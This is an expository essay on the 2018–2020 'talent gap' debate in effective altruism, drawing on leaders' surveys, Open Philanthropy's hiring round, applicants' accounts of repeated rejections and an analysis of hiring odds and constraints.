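The new researcher is worth less than half as much as the present one, although they are equally good at the job. If she had never applied, the employer would have hired the runner-up and lost only $50,000. So one more excellent applicant is worth a ninth of the figure the employer would give in the survey, and an applicant who would not have come first is worth nothing to the employer.

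Now suppose managers' time is worth 50% more. Supervision and search then cost $600,000, which reduces the net value of the new researcher to zero. The researcher already on staff is still worth $300,000. This employer could truthfully say that its last hire was worth a lot and still be right not to recruit anyone.

The gap between the best applicant and the next can be much wider than in this example. 80,000 Hours imagines three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year and who each take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing to the employer, so the first is worth five times as much as the second despite producing only 36 per cent more. If real candidates differ like this, organisations would have good reason to want more applicants and to reject nearly all of them.

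A high answer can also mean that an organisation has little use for more money. If its donors already fund everything it wants to do, another $1 million changes little, so it would want a large sum to give up a hire. Its leaders could have considered passing the money on to a poorer charity, but 80,000 Hours suspected that many did not. In that case the figure mostly shows that the organisation is a poor place to donate, and someone earning to give can donate elsewhere.

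### The objections of October 2018

On 9 October 2018, 80,000 Hours announced the latest results on the EA Forum in *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018). The next day, a commenter who recruited for Rethink Priorities and two other EA organisations wrote that none of them had trouble finding junior staff and that they were turning down very strong candidates for senior posts. The commenter felt short of money and of capacity to manage people, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire.

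Another comment that day pointed out that EA organisations filled only a few dozen roles a year, while applications had risen sharply in number and quality. Even very able people who had taken the talk of "talent constraints" seriously were now finding that they had little chance of a job. By 11 October this was being called the "EA talent paradox", because organisations said they needed talent but many people in the movement could not get hired by them.

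The employers who reported plenty of good candidates were not mainly AI safety groups. The Rethink Priorities commenter wondered whether giving less weight to the long-term future had attracted a different and stronger pool of applicants. In December, Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes giving to fight poverty, also reported having plenty of good candidates. He was confident that the charity could hire good people if it had more money. The Life You Can Save had taken part in the 2016 survey but was not among the organisations named in 2017 or 2018.

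### 80,000 Hours' reply

80,000 Hours replied on 12 October with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), and edited the survey article the same day to make its conclusions clearer. In the reply, it estimated that the organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the past year, more than critics might have thought, but it did not say how many of those jobs were in AI safety.

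Its main explanation was the difference between a past hire and a future one. All the organisations were small, and a team that grows too quickly becomes hard to coordinate. If an organisation can absorb only a few people a year, it will want the best person for each place and turn away many others who could do the job. Managers are also cautious because a bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. New staff may also need long training before anyone trusts them with important tasks.

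The reply resolves the apparent contradiction. An organisation can sensibly value its last recruit at $450,000, hire one person this year and reject a good candidate. 80,000 Hours also drew the right lesson for applicants. It explained that being talent-constrained did not mean an organisation was about to hire many people, described the jobs as "great roles to aim for, but with a high risk of not working out", and recommended a solid back-up plan.

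The critics accepted most of this but thought the real problem was the message. One pointed out that nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more funding, yet 80,000 Hours called organisations talent-constrained when they could not use the talent available. The commenter suggested that these organisations lacked the capacity to employ people. 80,000 Hours conceded in the post that its articles had not emphasised these points enough. The staff member who wrote the survey question added in the comments that the framing had probably been a mistake.

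80,000 Hours had written that the figures were most relevant to someone with a job offer who was deciding whether to earn to give instead. Another commenter objected that such a person has not yet been trained or earned anyone's trust, so most of the costs of hiring them are still to come, and every reason why hiring is expensive is a reason to prefer donating. The staff member agreed that the figures were "still not quite right" for such a person, and guessed that about half of the costs had been incurred by the time of an offer. The staff member also argued that donations pay for new staff, who take up just as much of managers' time. The commenter granted that the costs would then cancel out, but did not expect organisations to spend extra donations on hiring when something other than money was limiting their growth.

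Someone else from 80,000 Hours defended the figures with a simple model. In it, an organisation spends $1 million a year and does $10 million worth of good, and one more hire would add $1 million worth. That is only a 10 per cent improvement, so managers may have higher priorities than recruiting, but the hire would still do as much good as a very large donor.

The commenter replied that the $1 million leaves out the managers' time. If the managers could have used that time to produce $950,000 in another way, the hire adds only $50,000, and a person who could donate more than that should donate instead. This seems right, and it is the same subtraction as in the example above.

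### What happens to the runner-up

The same commenter returned to the earlier thread on 24 October to offer another interpretation of the large figures, based on replaceability. Suppose the better of two candidates would do $500,000 worth of good a year and the second $400,000. The employer gains only $100,000 a year from the better candidate's application, but the world gains close to $500,000 if the second candidate finds other work that is nearly as useful.

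The commenter thought the movement had assumed that the second candidate would find such work. That had seemed credible two years earlier, the commenter wrote, but by October 2018 the runner-up would more likely than not spend a long time unemployed or keep an ordinary job and donate far less than $400,000. Junior posts already had a large pool of good applicants, so one more applicant added only the amount by which they were better than the next candidate. The commenter relied partly on private knowledge of who was in that pool, which outsiders could not check. The recruiter for Rethink Priorities agreed, after a hiring round with more excellent applicants than the organisation could hire.

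In the comments on its reply, an 80,000 Hours staff member also described the opposite problem, in which people nearly did not apply because they thought they had no chance, and then got the job. Encouraging everyone to apply would find more such people but would also leave more rejected applicants discouraged. 80,000 Hours was unsure how to balance the two. Another commenter suggested clearer hiring criteria, so that more people would consider each job but fewer would apply.

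### From dollar values to management capacity

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added notices about the term "talent gaps" to the 2017 and 2018 articles and to Todd's 2015 post, with a link to a longer article on the misconceptions. In May it added that the precise dollar figures were not a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers. It now estimated that about 20 organisations had roughly 20 to 40 openings a year between them, and that any one application had a less than 10 per cent chance of success. It explained that the high dollar figures might even mean the jobs were harder to get, because very few people suited them. For comparison, Rethink Charity found 607 people that year who had applied to EA organisations or planned to work at one but had never worked at one.

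80,000 Hours also drafted a better question, which would ask leaders to choose between two offers from a genie. The genie would either create an applicant who was better than the next best candidate by as much as the leader's last hire had seemed to be, or give a sum of money to whichever organisations the leader chose. This would measure what an applicant adds to the existing pool, and it would stop leaders from undervaluing money they could not use themselves. Rethink Priorities helped to run a redesigned survey in 2024, with 25 respondents.

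The fourth survey went out around the start of July 2019, and Gertler (2019) published the results that November in *EA Leaders Forum*. Of the 56 people who received it, 33 answered, seven of them from FHI, MIRI, DeepMind and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, Gertler acknowledged that the event leaned towards people focused on the long-term future. Respondents again said that the skills the movement most needed were government and policy expertise and management. Machine learning and AI expertise made up about 7 per cent of answers, both for the movement and for respondents' own organisations.

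The published results contained no dollar values for hires. The talent scale had also changed, and now ran from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that an organisation could hire many outstanding candidates if it wanted to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. A score of 5 meant that it could not get any of the people it needed to grow. Under this wording, an employer with excellent applicants but nobody to manage them should have given itself a low score.

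Gertler nevertheless found that the ratings had barely changed since 2018. Either most of these employers found it hard to attract the people they needed, or they answered from habit and paid little attention to the new definition. Their comments suggest the definition did not cover the whole problem. When Gertler asked what else held them back, they mentioned the capacity to manage and train new staff far more often than anything else. One respondent wrote that learning to do new kinds of work, and training people to do it, limited the organisation "much more than the availability of good candidates".

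## The 2018 hiring rounds and the people they turned away

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts to enlarge its research team, and by December it had hired five. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, managed the search and described it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*.

These jobs were at a funder, and only part of the work concerned AI. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) lists AI risk as one of six areas that received most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Nearly everyone who reached the trial stage had to evaluate the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Some of the new analysts were due to work on questions such as how likely transformative AI was to arrive by 2036. The round is therefore evidence about EA organisations in general.

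### Five hires from more than a hundred strong résumés

Applicants first sent a résumé. Those who passed did three work tests at home and then had an interview, usually remote. The last stage was a three-month in-person work trial. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for their time on the tests. Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance pay if they did not get the job. Muehlhauser had feared that such a demanding process would drive good people away, but fewer than 1 per cent of applicants explicitly withdrew.

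| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Very strong résumé and apparent commitment to the mission | More than 100 |
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5 (four after the trial, one without it) |

Muehlhauser gives no total for applications, but someone who went through the process later wrote that many hundreds of people had applied. If 500 people applied, the acceptance rate was 1 per cent. Even among people with very strong résumés, fewer than one in 20 got a job.

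Muehlhauser's main lesson was that the available talent was strong but Open Philanthropy was poor at assessing and using it. The organisation had never done much of the work it was hiring for, so it had no finished examples and few training materials. Trialists did not always know what good work looked like or how staff would judge them, and they found the trial more stressful than Muehlhauser had expected. Staff usually needed about two months of the trial to tell who suited the job, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could cut this to less than four to six weeks.

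The work tests had problems too. Some came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser thought these were fairer and more reliable, but they did not closely resemble the job. A new test written by Open Philanthropy, which imitated the evaluation of a possible grant, was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. In a forum comment, Muehlhauser explained that a very good score on this test usually meant a decent chance that the person would suit the job, but after a middling or low score, staff often could not tell. He thought the process probably rejected many people who would have done the job well, or could have after three months of training.

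A rejection at the test stage was thus weak evidence about the applicant's ability. It is harder to say how many of the 100 or more strong applicants Open Philanthropy should have wanted. Muehlhauser suspected that "multiple candidates" it could not hire had the potential to excel there in the future, a much weaker claim than saying that all of them did.

Personal connections mattered even though anyone could apply. Of the 58 best performers, 90 per cent had seen the advertisement through more than one source in Open Philanthropy's existing networks, and none had come from cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought there was at least a one-in-four chance that three of the five hires would not have applied without direct encouragement.

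Work visas were another obstacle. About 40 per cent of all applicants, and 30 per cent of the best performers on the tests, would have needed one to work in the United States. Open Philanthropy found them fairly difficult to get in 2018, although it had improved its options by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of the strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers. It decided not to run such a large trial again. Karnofsky reported that by April 2019 it was running another search for research analysts, but had not advertised this one publicly and was not taking new applications.

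### Acceptance rates elsewhere

The blogger agent18 gathered figures from other hiring rounds in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020) and an earlier draft, *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020). Agent18 had no examples from MIRI or FHI, and the figures include no acceptance rate for any AI safety research job. The employers covered worked mainly on problems other than AI safety.

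| Employer and opening | Year | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Foundation, one research and one operations analyst | 2018 | 66 | 2 | 3% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, training programme for charity founders | 2019 | About 140 | 17 | About 12% |
| Charity Entrepreneurship, same programme | 2020 | About 2,000 | 15 to 20 places | Under 1% |
| Fish Welfare Initiative, two research posts | 2019 | About 80 | 2 | 2.4% |

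Some of these numbers are approximate. Another forum user put the number of applicants to the Effective Altruism Foundation's round at 68, citing the foundation's write-up. Agent18 obtained some of the information on Charity Entrepreneurship by email, so outsiders cannot check it. The earlier draft also gives 59 as the number of people who went through Open Philanthropy's work tests, while Muehlhauser reports 58 top performers. It gives Open Philanthropy's hiring target as five analysts, but neither Muehlhauser nor Karnofsky mentions a target.

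In its round, the Effective Altruism Foundation interviewed ten of 66 applicants, gave four of them trials and hired two. Like Open Philanthropy, the foundation found most of its promising candidates through its own networks and the movement, and it thought encouraging particular people to apply was crucial. It kept applications open for only two weeks, which it later called possible but not ideal.

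Agent18 compared these rates with the 2018 undergraduate admission rates at Harvard (5.2 per cent) and Stanford (4.7 per cent). The comparison gives a sense of scale but is weak evidence of how good the applicants were, because an acceptance rate falls whenever more people apply for the same number of places. Charity Entrepreneurship's rate, for example, fell from about 12 per cent to under 1 per cent in a year because applications rose more than tenfold.

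An employer with a low acceptance rate may still be short of good candidates. Charity Entrepreneurship had about 20 places in its 2019 programme, turned away almost nine in ten applicants and still filled only 17. It told agent18 that it would have taken more people if there had been better candidates.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also hired in 2018, for events, local group support, grants and operations. Its *CEA update, September 2018* (2018) says it was impressed by the "excellent calibre" of the applicants, and its *CEA update, October/November 2018* (2018) announced six new staff. Neither update gives the number of applicants.

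### Twenty applications and no offer

In February 2019 someone posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum under the pseudonym "EA applicant", so that future employers outside the movement would not find the post. The author had applied for 20 positions in twelve months without an offer, and listed them all with the hours each application had taken.

| Position | Hours | How it ended |
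|---|---|---|
| FHI, Research Scholars Programme | 50 | No offer after the second work test |
| Open Philanthropy, grant for early-career biosecurity researchers | 40 | No grant |
| Chief of staff to William MacAskill | 32 | No offer after a two-day work trial, the final stage |
| Global Priorities Institute, head of research operations | 32 | No offer after a work trial, the final stage |
| Open Philanthropy, research analyst | 22 | Out after a work test |
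| FHI, two academic project manager posts | 20 | No offer after final interviews |
| Effective Giving UK, researcher | 15 | No offer after what seemed to be the final interview |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, programme manager | 15 | Withdrew before the final work test |
| CEA, local group specialist | 12 | Out after a work test |
| Research assistant to Toby Ord | 12 | Out after a work test |
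| Center for Health Security, analyst | 10 | Employer decided to hire nobody |
| CEA, operations specialist | 9 | Out after an interview |
| CEA, grants evaluator | 7 | Out after the first interview |
| LEAN, manager | 6 | Out after a work test |
| Veddis, researcher | 6 | Withdrew before the final work trial |
| Ought, chief operating officer | 4 | Withdrew because of visa problems |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, biosecurity researcher | 3 | Out at the first stage |
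| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, academic project manager | 2 | Out at the first stage |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, researcher | 1 | No reply |

The hours add up to 298, or about seven and a half working weeks, which matches the author's estimate of seven to eight. The author guessed that the total would roughly double if it included time spent finding vacancies, choosing between them and looking into visas. Employers paid for work tests or trials in four of the 20 cases.

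None of the 20 was a technical AI safety research job. The jobs closest to AI safety were support roles, such as managing FHI's programme on the governance of AI or running operations at Ought, an AI research nonprofit. Several others were in biosecurity, which suited the author's medical training. The author stressed that all the positions were in long-termist work, movement building or activities such as grantmaking, and that global health or animal welfare might be different.

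The list also contains fewer rejections than the headline number. The author withdrew from three processes, one employer hired nobody and another never answered. That leaves 15 rejections, five of them at what was or seemed to be the final stage. After most of these, the employer told the author that the application had been good enough but someone else's was better. The more specific criticism differed each time.

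On paper, the author looked like the kind of person the movement had been asking for. The author had written eight peer-reviewed publications while studying and ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students. The author also knew several people with similar records who had each applied for at least five positions in the movement and got none. They were postgraduates at highly competitive universities or in highly competitive subjects, were in the top 5 per cent of their courses, and had done impressive things outside their studies, such as leading a local EA group.

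### Why the author had expected to succeed

Muehlhauser asked in the comments what would have made the most difference. The author replied that the main mistake was thinking that EA organisations were desperate for people and that jobs would be easy to get. The author accepted the blame for this, but had attended several EA Global conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, and thought it was easy to get that impression.

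People who knew the movement well had the same idea. Staff at EA organisations, some of them senior, were surprised to hear that another organisation had turned the author down. More than one person seriously suggested that the author apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a job that went to the chief operating officer of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The author estimated that around half the employers said they were surprised by how strong the applicants were.

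The author had other reasons to keep applying. Getting far in a few of the processes was encouraging. 80,000 Hours emailed vacancies at EA organisations, whereas the author would have had to find and assess biosecurity jobs elsewhere without help. A job at a well-known EA organisation also felt like success, while more training felt like years of work before any chance to contribute.

The author had asked ten people they considered very knowledgeable to rank the same list of options. Six put the research analyst job at Open Philanthropy first. In the vote for the best of the remaining options, management at an EA organisation and a master's degree in machine learning, as preparation for AI safety research, got three and a half votes each, and biosecurity got three.

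None of the ten could have known how the Open Philanthropy round would turn out, and a job there may still have been the best option for someone who could get it. But the ranking left out the odds of being hired. The author wrote that knowing those odds would have meant choosing applications more carefully and looking at other careers sooner.

The rejections hurt more because the movement had seemed to badly need people. The author described the message it seemed to send, while warning that nobody had literally said it. The movement had first persuaded people that their other plans for doing good were not very useful and that money was not needed either, and then said it badly needed people. After 20 applications, it seemed to add that "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". The author wrote of feeling like a loser who would never contribute anything.

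### Other applicants' figures

The post became one of the most upvoted in the forum's history, and other people added their own figures in the comments. One commenter had spent at least 220 hours on a change of career in 2018, about 101 of them on particular applications. This person's applications were closer to AI safety than the author's:

- OpenAI rejected an application to its fellows programme after more than six months. The commenter had spent five hours on the form and 175 hours studying machine learning.
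- AI Safety Camp, a short volunteer-run research programme, offered a place after an application that took about an hour.
- AI Impacts gave the commenter an interview. The commenter had already spent most of 44 hours on a work sample that nobody had asked to be so thorough, and withdrew after accepting a place at FHI.
- FHI's Research Scholars Programme made an offer after 30 hours of work on the application.

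The commenter could afford all this because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents who would have housed them if necessary. They had spent between 10 and 50 per cent of their readily available money on a week in San Francisco to attend a conference and ask for advice. The commenter thought the movement was losing people with less money or family support.

Another commenter applied for around ten roles, spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over roughly five months of 2018, and got a job at CEA. Employers paid $1,530 for some of those hours, and CEA paid about $1,500 more for a trial of a week and a half. By the time of that trial, CEA had about as many openings as candidates.

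Several of the commenter's applications were for support roles at AI safety organisations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, offered them a job as a communications and executive assistant after two interviews. The commenter thought there had been very few candidates for it. AI Impacts offered a paid work trial after about two hours of interviews. Ought and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did not make an offer. One person's guess about one job is weak evidence, but it suggests that some AI safety employers were not as crowded with applicants as Open Philanthropy and CEA.

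The commenter also said organisations referred candidates to one another, always with permission. Open Philanthropy hired someone else for an operations job and referred the commenter to CEA. After the commenter volunteered at a CEA event, CEA recommended them to MIRI for work on its retreats, which was how the commenter heard about a vacancy at MIRI. An unsuccessful application could therefore lead to other openings, at least for candidates who had nearly been hired.

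Not everyone thought these searches were unusual. One commenter said people with science doctorates often spend months looking for work, and some academics apply for 50 or more professorships, which easily takes over 100 hours. The commenter who found work at CEA had spent no more time on most EA applications than on applications to companies after college.

### Depression, class and invitations to apply

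Some applicants suffered much more than lost time. One commenter had recently graduated from one of the world's top universities and had devoted much of their student life to the movement. Well-informed friends had fully expected them to work for an EA organisation. The commenter made more than 20 unsuccessful applications over seven months, which worsened their depression and anxiety. They had begun to stop thinking of themselves as an effective altruist.

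Another commenter described a year and a half of severe depression and attributed part of it to class. The commenter wrote that the movement's professional circles consisted largely of ambitious people from elite universities, whose habits were unfamiliar to someone from an ordinary background. A job at Google sounded as remote as becoming an astronaut, but a job at a small nonprofit with people who shared one's values sounded achievable, so failing to get one hurt more. An employer might propose a two-week work trial without realising that the applicant would have to quit another job to do it.

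Muehlhauser replied that he had grown up in rural Minnesota, dropped out of university and worked in a six-person computer repair shop. He did not recognise every part of the description, and he thought EA employers paid less attention to credentials than most elite employers. The commenter agreed that the movement was unusually meritocratic but thought this made rejection harder to bear, because people can more easily dismiss a harsh judgement from those they distrust.

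Employers' invitations to apply also raised false hopes. The person who wrote the original post had received several heavily personalised ones and at first thought they meant being halfway to a job. A friend had recently announced getting something very close to a job offer, but it was a well-written invitation to apply. The writer suggested that organisations say how many such invitations they send.

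Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy's invitations had been only lightly personalised, but that its hiring committee was now discussing the problem. Open Philanthropy had good reason to keep sending some invitations, because personal encouragement had plausibly brought in three of its five new analysts. Telling recipients how many people had been invited would let an employer keep this benefit while misleading fewer of them.

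### How the employers answered

Muehlhauser, who had just run the largest of these hiring rounds, confirmed that he had to reject many people with impressive résumés. He thought it had become much harder to get a job at the leading EA organisations over the previous couple of years, and that many people in the movement, including himself to some extent, had not realised this until very recently.

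He also worried about some people who had reacted the opposite way and started saying that they should not apply because they would waste employers' time. He told them that Open Philanthropy could always reject a larger share of applicants at each stage, but could not assess someone who never applied. Someone from MIRI agreed and wondered whether MIRI could give applicants a better idea of what to expect. An 80,000 Hours staff member also replied, mainly about the organization's coaching and its use of the term "talent gaps".

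The thread led to at least one immediate change. Open Philanthropy had set no time limit for one of its three work tests, telling applicants only that people had usually spent two to eight hours on it. The author spent 16 hours, and three acquaintances spent eight, 16 and 24. Muehlhauser called the missing limit an oversight and added one to the draft for the next round. The author doubted this would be enough, because people who knew how competitive the job was would be tempted to exceed an unenforced limit.

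Applicants for FHI's Research Scholars Programme had to write a research proposal. One applicant spent 30 hours on it, and four others spent between a day and several weeks.

Someone from Charity Science, which worked on global health, explained how its process kept the cost down for most people:

| Point of rejection | Share of applicants | Hours spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter and résumé | 50% | 3 |
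| First interview | 20% | 5 |
| First work test | 15% | 10 |
| Second interview | 5% | 12 |
| Second work test | 5% | 17 |
| Paid two-month trial | 2.5% | 337 |
| Hired | 2.5% | |

The hours are estimates, and the commenter raised the first from one hour to three after others objected. In this process, 70 per cent of applicants were out after about five hours. Strong candidates who just miss out lose the most time, as the applicant who wrote the original post did. Most employers liked the application enough to continue, so the applicant spent an average of 15 hours on each position.

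### What these accounts are evidence of

The thread cannot show what share of applicants had a year like the author's, because people chose whether to write about their experience. Someone whose first application succeeded had little reason to write. One commenter said that the author of such a post is likely to be an outlier, while another doubted that this author was one. The author knew nobody else who had applied for so many positions, but had received several private messages from people with similar experiences. The votes don't show how common the experience was either, because people could upvote the post out of sympathy or because they found the figures useful.

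A single case can still disprove the general claim that EA organisations were short of able, committed people of every kind, because in such a shortage someone with this record would have found a job within 20 attempts. The accounts are also good evidence of what applicants believed and how much time they spent, since several people kept detailed records. But they don't reliably show how well the unsuccessful applicants would have done the work, which only the employers could judge. The best source on that is Muehlhauser, who had a professional reason to find fault with the applicants and still described the pool as strong.

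The thread contains very little evidence about AI safety research itself, but Richard Ngo's account, published elsewhere, describes a relatively easy path into the field. Ngo had read about the talent gap in AI safety and expected to enter very easily. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, he recalls feeling disillusioned when people gave him the reasonable advice to get a doctorate first. After his master's degree, however, he interned at FHI, then worked for two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. His case is no more representative than the others, since he also chose to tell his story. Together, his case and the CHAI offer are a reason not to assume that the odds at Open Philanthropy applied to technical AI safety.

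### The odds of 20 rejections

Many unsuccessful applicants wondered what was wrong with them, but a good applicant can be rejected many times by chance. If each application has the same independent chance *p* of producing an offer, the chance of getting no offers from *n* applications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per application | No offer after 7 | No offer after 20 | Applications needed for an even chance of an offer |
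|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 67% | 35 |
| 5% | 70% | 36% | 14 |
| 10% | 48% | 12% | 7 |

Acceptance rates in 2018 and 2019 were mostly between 2 and 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, two out of three people who made 20 applications would end the year without an offer, and at 5 per cent more than one in three would. At the 2 per cent rate, an even chance of at least one offer would take 35 applications, which is about 525 hours, or 13 working weeks, at the author's average of 15 hours per application.

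An acceptance rate averages over all applicants, including those with no realistic prospect, so a strong candidate's chance is higher. That makes the author's 20 failures more surprising than they appear from the table, especially the five at the final stage. If half of all finalists get the job, as in the Effective Altruism Foundation's round, the chance of losing five finals in a row is about 3 per cent. If a third do, as in Open Philanthropy's trial, it is 13 per cent. The author's finals may have had more candidates per job than either of these, so bad luck remains a possible explanation.

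Real applications are also not independent. Applicants send much the same CV to employers who look for similar qualities, so whatever counts against them in one round is likely to do so in the next. The strongest rivals apply for many of the same jobs. Some employers share their impressions of candidates, which can help or hurt.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Half of a group of applicants have a 10 per cent chance at every employer, and the other half have none, perhaps because they lack something all the employers want. The average chance per application is 5 per cent, as in the middle row of the table. After 20 applications, 12 per cent of the first half and all of the second half have no offer. That is 56 per cent of the whole group, compared with 36 per cent if everyone had a 5 per cent chance.

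An applicant in this example can also learn from a run of rejections. If they don't know which half they are in, they should start by estimating a 5 per cent chance of success with each application. That estimate should fall to about 3 per cent after seven rejections and about 1 per cent after 20. Seven rejections would be a reason to start looking elsewhere as well, and 20 would be a reason to stop, unless the applicant had some encouragement, such as reaching several final rounds.

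Sending more applications can improve one person's odds but not everyone's, because the number of jobs stays the same. If all the applicants send twice as many, the average chance of each application halves.

### Denise Melchin's seven applications

Denise Melchin, who had been involved in the movement since 2012, applied for about seven research and grantmaking roles in 2018. She reached the final stage four times but received no offers. In *My mistakes on the path to impact* (2020), she blames much of what went wrong on her own decisions, but also describes how talk of a talent shortage influenced them.

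Until 2015 she had been prepared to earn to give, enter academia or work in advocacy. Then people in the movement began to say it was talent-constrained, and she took it for granted that an EA organisation would employ her after her mathematics degree. She stopped trying to do well in the degree because good grades seemed unnecessary. She built up few skills that other employers would want, and her only two internships were unpaid and at EA organisations.

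Melchin later thought she had listened too much to the version of the message circulating in the community and too little to what 80,000 Hours had written, which also advised readers to keep their options open and have a back-up plan. She had treated encouraging remarks as promises, too, and when the leader of one organisation said she could work there, she took it literally.

Melchin came closest to a job in Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, when she was one of the few people offered a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy then found that it could not provide a visa. She assumed that getting so far in such a well-regarded process would make it easy to find a job elsewhere in the movement, but it did not. In 2019 she worked part-time as a researcher's assistant, paid from a grant, but stopped because the work did not seem to lead to a secure position.

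Looking back, she thought seven applications were far too few for anyone who wanted a job. If each had a 5 per cent chance of success, 70 per cent of people who sent seven would get no offer. At the time she had searched for meaning in every result and often wondered whether something was seriously wrong with her. She would have applied for more jobs, but she was interested only in EA organisations, and they had too few vacancies.

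A commenter on her post applied for about 30 such roles in 2019 and received two offers. The next year, with some research experience at an EA organisation, the commenter received four offers from about 11 applications, a rise in success rate from about 7 per cent to 36 per cent. Early rejections may therefore be a poor guide to someone's chances after a first job in the field. Melchin replied that jobs at EA organisations differ too much to ask meaningfully about one's chances of getting "an EA job", and that people should think about which field and kind of role would suit them.

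She was unemployed or underemployed for more than two years, and she cried about it every week. In late 2019 she began applying for ordinary jobs open to science and mathematics graduates without experience. In January 2020 she started as a data analyst in the British civil service, and her misery was "basically cured overnight". By November she had been promoted to a job with management responsibilities.

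## Why a shortage of people and a surplus of applicants can coexist

Between late 2018 and mid-2019, members of the movement offered several explanations for how employers could be short of people while applicants like Melchin could not get hired. Some thought employers needed skills that few applicants had. Others pointed to a lack of people who could assess applicants or manage new staff, to hiring through personal contacts, or to low pay. By July 2020, there were enough theories for Agarwalla (2020) to compile them in *Collection of constraints in EA*. Nearly all of them concern EA organisations in general, and some fit AI safety better than others.

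### Two vacancies with 200 applicants each

Suppose two employers each hire one researcher from 200 applicants. Only 2 of the first employer's applicants could do the job well, compared with 30 of the second's.

| | Employer with 2 suitable applicants | Employer with 30 suitable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Suitable people rejected | 1 | 29 |
| Chance that every suitable person declines, if each would decline half the time | 25% | About one in a billion |
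| Posts filled if a donor pays for ten | 2 | 10 |

Both employers have the same acceptance rate, but only the first is short of people. It could easily end up hiring nobody, which would leave most of the donor's money for new posts unspent. The second could hire 10 people from the same pool and still turn away 20 who would have done the job well.

80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) suggested that employers publish their ratios of applicants to hires so that people could plan. A commenter doubted that this would help, because Walmart in Washington, DC, has "something like a 2.6% acceptance rate". If that figure, an aside in a forum thread, is roughly right, Walmart accepted about the same share of applicants as the Fish Welfare Initiative did for its research posts (2.4 per cent), and a smaller share than Harvard (5.2 per cent). The commenter also thought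 averages would mislead applicants. If the ten best candidates for an operations job all have 15 years of experience, it doesn't matter that the median candidate has less than one.

80,000 Hours made a similar point using acceptance rates. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3 to 30 per cent, so even an employer that badly needed staff would reject most applicants.

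More useful figures would be how many applicants met the employer's standard, how many posts stayed empty after a search, and whether hiring rose when the budget did. Few employers published such figures. Charity Entrepreneurship, which left about three of its 20 training places empty in 2019 because it didn't find better candidates, looks like the first employer. Open Philanthropy, which had 100 or more strong résumés, looks more like the second, at least until the work tests. Neither organization was filling AI safety research jobs.

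### Skills that few applicants have

80,000 Hours' own explanation was the one Todd had given Spartz, that each field lacks particular kinds of people. 80,000 Hours listed four for work on AI:

- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those who could do field-defining work
- operations staff who could run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 people, and who understand the long-term issues
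- strategy and policy researchers who can turn a vague problem into clear questions in a field without established methods
- people with the expertise and record to get influential government jobs, who also know about AI risk and are dedicated to reducing it

Most of these profiles combine a professional skill with an unusual interest, and people with both are much rarer than people with either one. An employer might receive 200 applications, ten from skilled professionals and 20 from people who care deeply about AI risk. If the two traits are unrelated, on average only one applicant will have both. This is why 80,000 Hours thought a talent gap might even be evidence that most people can't easily contribute.

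In November 2020 Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had money to hire technical AI safety researchers, and that there were academic posts as well, so anyone above a certain level of skill could usually get a job. Employers could not quickly find more such people by spending more. As Todd had argued in 2015, the research needs people who care about the problem, and a salary doesn't make anyone care. Fellowships and outreach can produce more suitable researchers, but this takes years, and the money goes unspent in the meantime.

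If this explanation is right, specialist posts should attract few suitable people while generalist posts are crowded. Surveys of EA leaders suggest this is the case. The movement already had plenty of people who were extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism, and Jon Behar noticed, while researching *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019), that no respondent to the 2017 or 2018 survey had said it needed more. A commenter who worked for an EA organisation also had the impression that jobs for able generalists drew many applicants while some other posts had "few or zero appointable candidates".

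The claim about a threshold in AI safety is harder to check. Todd gave no numbers of vacancies or suitable applicants, and the argument can become circular if anyone who fails to get a job is assumed to be below the threshold. Researchers could test the claim by tracking how many rejected applicants later did good safety research elsewhere. If many did, employers had either too few places or poor ways of choosing.

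Todd applied the same reasoning to Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, with less success. The foundation was rich but had hired only some of the people it trialled, so he inferred that it still lacked researchers who could "hit the ground running". He admitted that he did not know its reasons. Muehlhauser, who did know them, had attributed the decision mainly to the organisation's own difficulty in assessing and using people.

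80,000 Hours reported that some jobs that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

### How much better the best applicant is

In the example of the two vacancies, every applicant is either suitable or unsuitable. But one suitable applicant may be much better than the next, and the size of that difference determines whether a crowded job is worth applying for.

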